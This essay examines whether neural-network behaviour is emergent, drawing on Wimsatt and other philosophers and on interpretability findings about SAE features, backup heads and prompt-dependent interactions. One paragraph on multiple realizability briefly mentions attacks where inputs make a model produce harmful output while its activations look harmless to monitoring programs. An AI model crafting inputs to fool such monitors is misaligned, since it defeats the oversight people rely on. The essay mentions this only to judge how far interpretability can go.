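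Part-by-part explanation may work better with larger or more meaningful parts. The philosopher Kathleen Creel argues that a map of components is not enough when the components are as tiny, simple and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers have found better units, such as circuits and SAE features. In one Anthropic study, an SAE turned a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which people found much easier to interpret than the neurons.

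But that study increased the number of parts from 512 neurons, which form about 131,000 pairs, to 4,000 features, which form about 8 million. Sparsity leaves fewer pairs to consider, because an explanation of one input needs only the active features. If 50 are active, there are 1,225 pairs. Other inputs activate other features, so the reduction is smaller when explaining the model's behavior in general.

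### From one prompt to others

A table that is complete for one prompt may be wrong for the next. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − t), where the rest of the prompt determines the threshold t.

| Threshold t | Output with neither input | With one | With both | Size of interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who tested only the first prompt would report two independent inputs. Testing only the second would suggest an AND gate, and testing only the third would suggest that the inputs don't matter. Each conclusion is correct for the prompt tested, but only the formula covers all three prompts.

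When a property depends on something outside the system, Wimsatt recommends drawing the system's boundary more widely so that the explanation covers the outside influence too. Here, that means treating t as another variable and finding out which words or components set it.

Rabiza similarly argues, following the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, that a good explanation should show how the outcome would differ under other conditions and should generalize across many of them. The full table for 16 features shows what happens when any combination of those features is removed on one prompt, but not what would happen if the prompt changed.

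Evidence on whether interactions carry over from one prompt to another is limited. On the name task, the circuit heads and the remaining heads opposed each other on 860 of 1,000 pairs of prompts, so their opposition is fairly stable across prompts of the same kind. For features, the low residuals come from models fitted to one prompt at a time, so they don't show that the same short list works for other prompts.

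### Criticisms of mechanistic interpretability

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer a network by finding the causal mechanisms inside it. Some critics think these researchers overlook emergence. The critics compare a language model to water. Someone who knew everything about individual molecules would still have to simulate vast numbers of them to predict how water behaves in a new situation. Likewise, the critics argue, understanding each circuit separately would not be enough to predict what a model does, so researchers should study models at several levels, including their overall behavior.

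The comparison with water is mainly about how much computation prediction takes. A simulation uses only the molecules, their arrangement and their interactions, so an accurate one would be a success for explanation by parts and organization. The critics have a better case against studies that stop at single components. But interpretability researchers have not entirely ignored interaction, since they found the backup heads by removing heads in groups.

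Some defenders share the critics' concern. Kästner and Crook object to what they call a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop separate methods to explain particular outputs to particular people. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When someone stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the influential parts of the image would pick out the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers found the reason by studying CLIP's neurons, some of which respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

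Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers need a holistic understanding of how a system works, and that mechanistic interpretability is the way to get it. By "holistic" they mean a focus on how the system's organization produces its behavior, which they consider compatible with reductionist methods. Williams and colleagues agree that behavior is important evidence. They recommend carefully designed tests of unusual cases and breakdowns, which can suggest what algorithm a model uses. These defenders therefore already accept the critics' demand for several levels of study.

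It is less certain that the approach can work for large models. Kästner and Crook reply that researchers needn't examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur within a network and abstract descriptions are often enough. They also expect findings about one model to carry over to others, because systems that perform complex tasks efficiently should become organized in similar ways. But most neighboring layers could replace each other in Llama-3.1-8B, while none could in Qwen3-8B. Models that differ in this way could still share circuits, but researchers will have to check each finding in each model.

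Another criticism is based on what philosophers call multiple realizability, meaning that a network can produce the same behavior in several ways. Attackers have found inputs that make a model produce harmful output while its activations look harmless to monitoring programs. Networks can also make up for deleted components by using others. Critics infer that knowing a model's internal structure may not be enough to predict or control what it does.

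Wimsatt thinks multiple realizability follows from the existence of levels of organization, so he finds it neither mysterious nor contrary to reductionism. For example, many arrangements of molecules have the same temperature, and physicists can still explain temperature through molecules. Backup heads give a network a second way to produce an answer, and researchers can locate them by testing components together. The attacks are harder to dismiss, because an explanation that holds for ordinary prompts may fail on inputs designed to defeat it, and nobody can test every possible input. This limits how far explanations generalize, and the limit would remain even if researchers knew every interaction on ordinary prompts.

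Williams and colleagues reject a different assumption, that a network has one true decomposition. They argue that researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may require dividing the network into different parts. They also reject the charge that the field is reductionist, because a mechanistic approach needn't treat lower levels as more important or more real.

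Although this pluralism lets someone choose parts that happen not to interact, incompleteness isn't a matter of taste, because the choice of parts doesn't determine the result. When researchers divided the same activations into SAE features and into random mixtures, they could measure which division gave the smaller residual. Wimsatt answers a similar worry, that emergence concerns only our knowledge of the world, by arguing that investigators can tell the effects of their tools from the properties of the object as long as they can vary both.

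### If nearly everything is emergent

Wimsatt's definition faces the objection that it makes emergence trivial. By his own count, eight of the ten examples in his table look like cases of emergence. A single interaction that affects a property is enough to make it emergent, so a trained network's behavior would almost inevitably qualify, and calling it emergent would tell us very little.

Wimsatt answers that the useful information is which conditions fail, by how much and for which parts. Similarly, most relationships between quantities are nonlinear, so a scientist who learns that one of them is nonlinear will want to know the shape of the curve. SAE features and backup heads both violate linearity. But an additive model is often accurate to within a few percent for the features, whereas adding up individual effects misses about half of the joint damage for the backup heads. A researcher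 could rely on single removals for a first estimate with the features but not with the backup heads.

Under this definition, Wimsatt expects science to find more emergence as it progresses, because he thinks early theories make systems look more aggregative than they are. On his account, finding more interactions in a network is a sign that the explanation is improving. Philosophers in the positivist tradition, by contrast, expected emergence to disappear as science explained more.

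Other philosophers define emergence more strictly. In *Précis of Metaphysical Emergence*, Wilson (2024) requires an emergent thing to depend on its material basis yet be partly autonomous from it, both in what it is and in what it can cause. Wilson distinguishes Weak emergence, which is compatible with the view that everything is ultimately physical, from Strong emergence, which is not. Wilson lists non-additivity as only one of many proposed criteria for autonomy, so an interaction between two heads would not settle whether a network's behavior is emergent in this sense. Nor would it be evidence of Strong emergence, because a computer calculates every step from the weights and the input.

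Many contemporary scientific emergentists hold what Gillett calls Mutualism, the view that parts have different powers in certain complex wholes and that the wholes determine those powers. If this were true of attention heads, a complete description of each head and its connections would leave out the network's influence on the heads' powers. But a head follows the same rule in any surroundings, so ordinary interactions among heads give no reason to think this influence exists.

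The definition in Franklin and Robertson (2021), *Emerging into the Rainforest*, fits trained networks more easily. They count an entity as emergent if it takes part in dependencies that are novel and that "screen off" lower-level details. Suppose B is a higher-level condition, A is its outcome and L is a lower-level description. Screening off then requires

P(A | B and L) = P(A | B),

although L does affect the probability of A when B is unknown. In their example, the motion of the molecules in a kettle affects whether the water boils. But once someone knows the temperature, the details of which molecule is where make no difference.

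Like Wimsatt, Franklin and Robertson consider emergence compatible with reduction, but they define it by screening off and novelty rather than by interaction. The total mass of a heap of stones screens off the individual masses when the question is whether the heap will tip a scale, because once the total is known, the individual masses make no difference. An aggregative property can therefore meet the screening-off condition, though it would also have to be novel. Parts can also interact strongly without forming any higher-level quantity that makes their details irrelevant.

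Where such a quantity exists, an explanation can leave out many interactions without becoming less accurate. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. The position would screen off the order of the moves if OthelloGPT's predictions depended on past moves only through the position. Researchers could then predict the model's moves from the position without listing the interactions among the heads and features that represent it, but they disagree about whether the model works this way.
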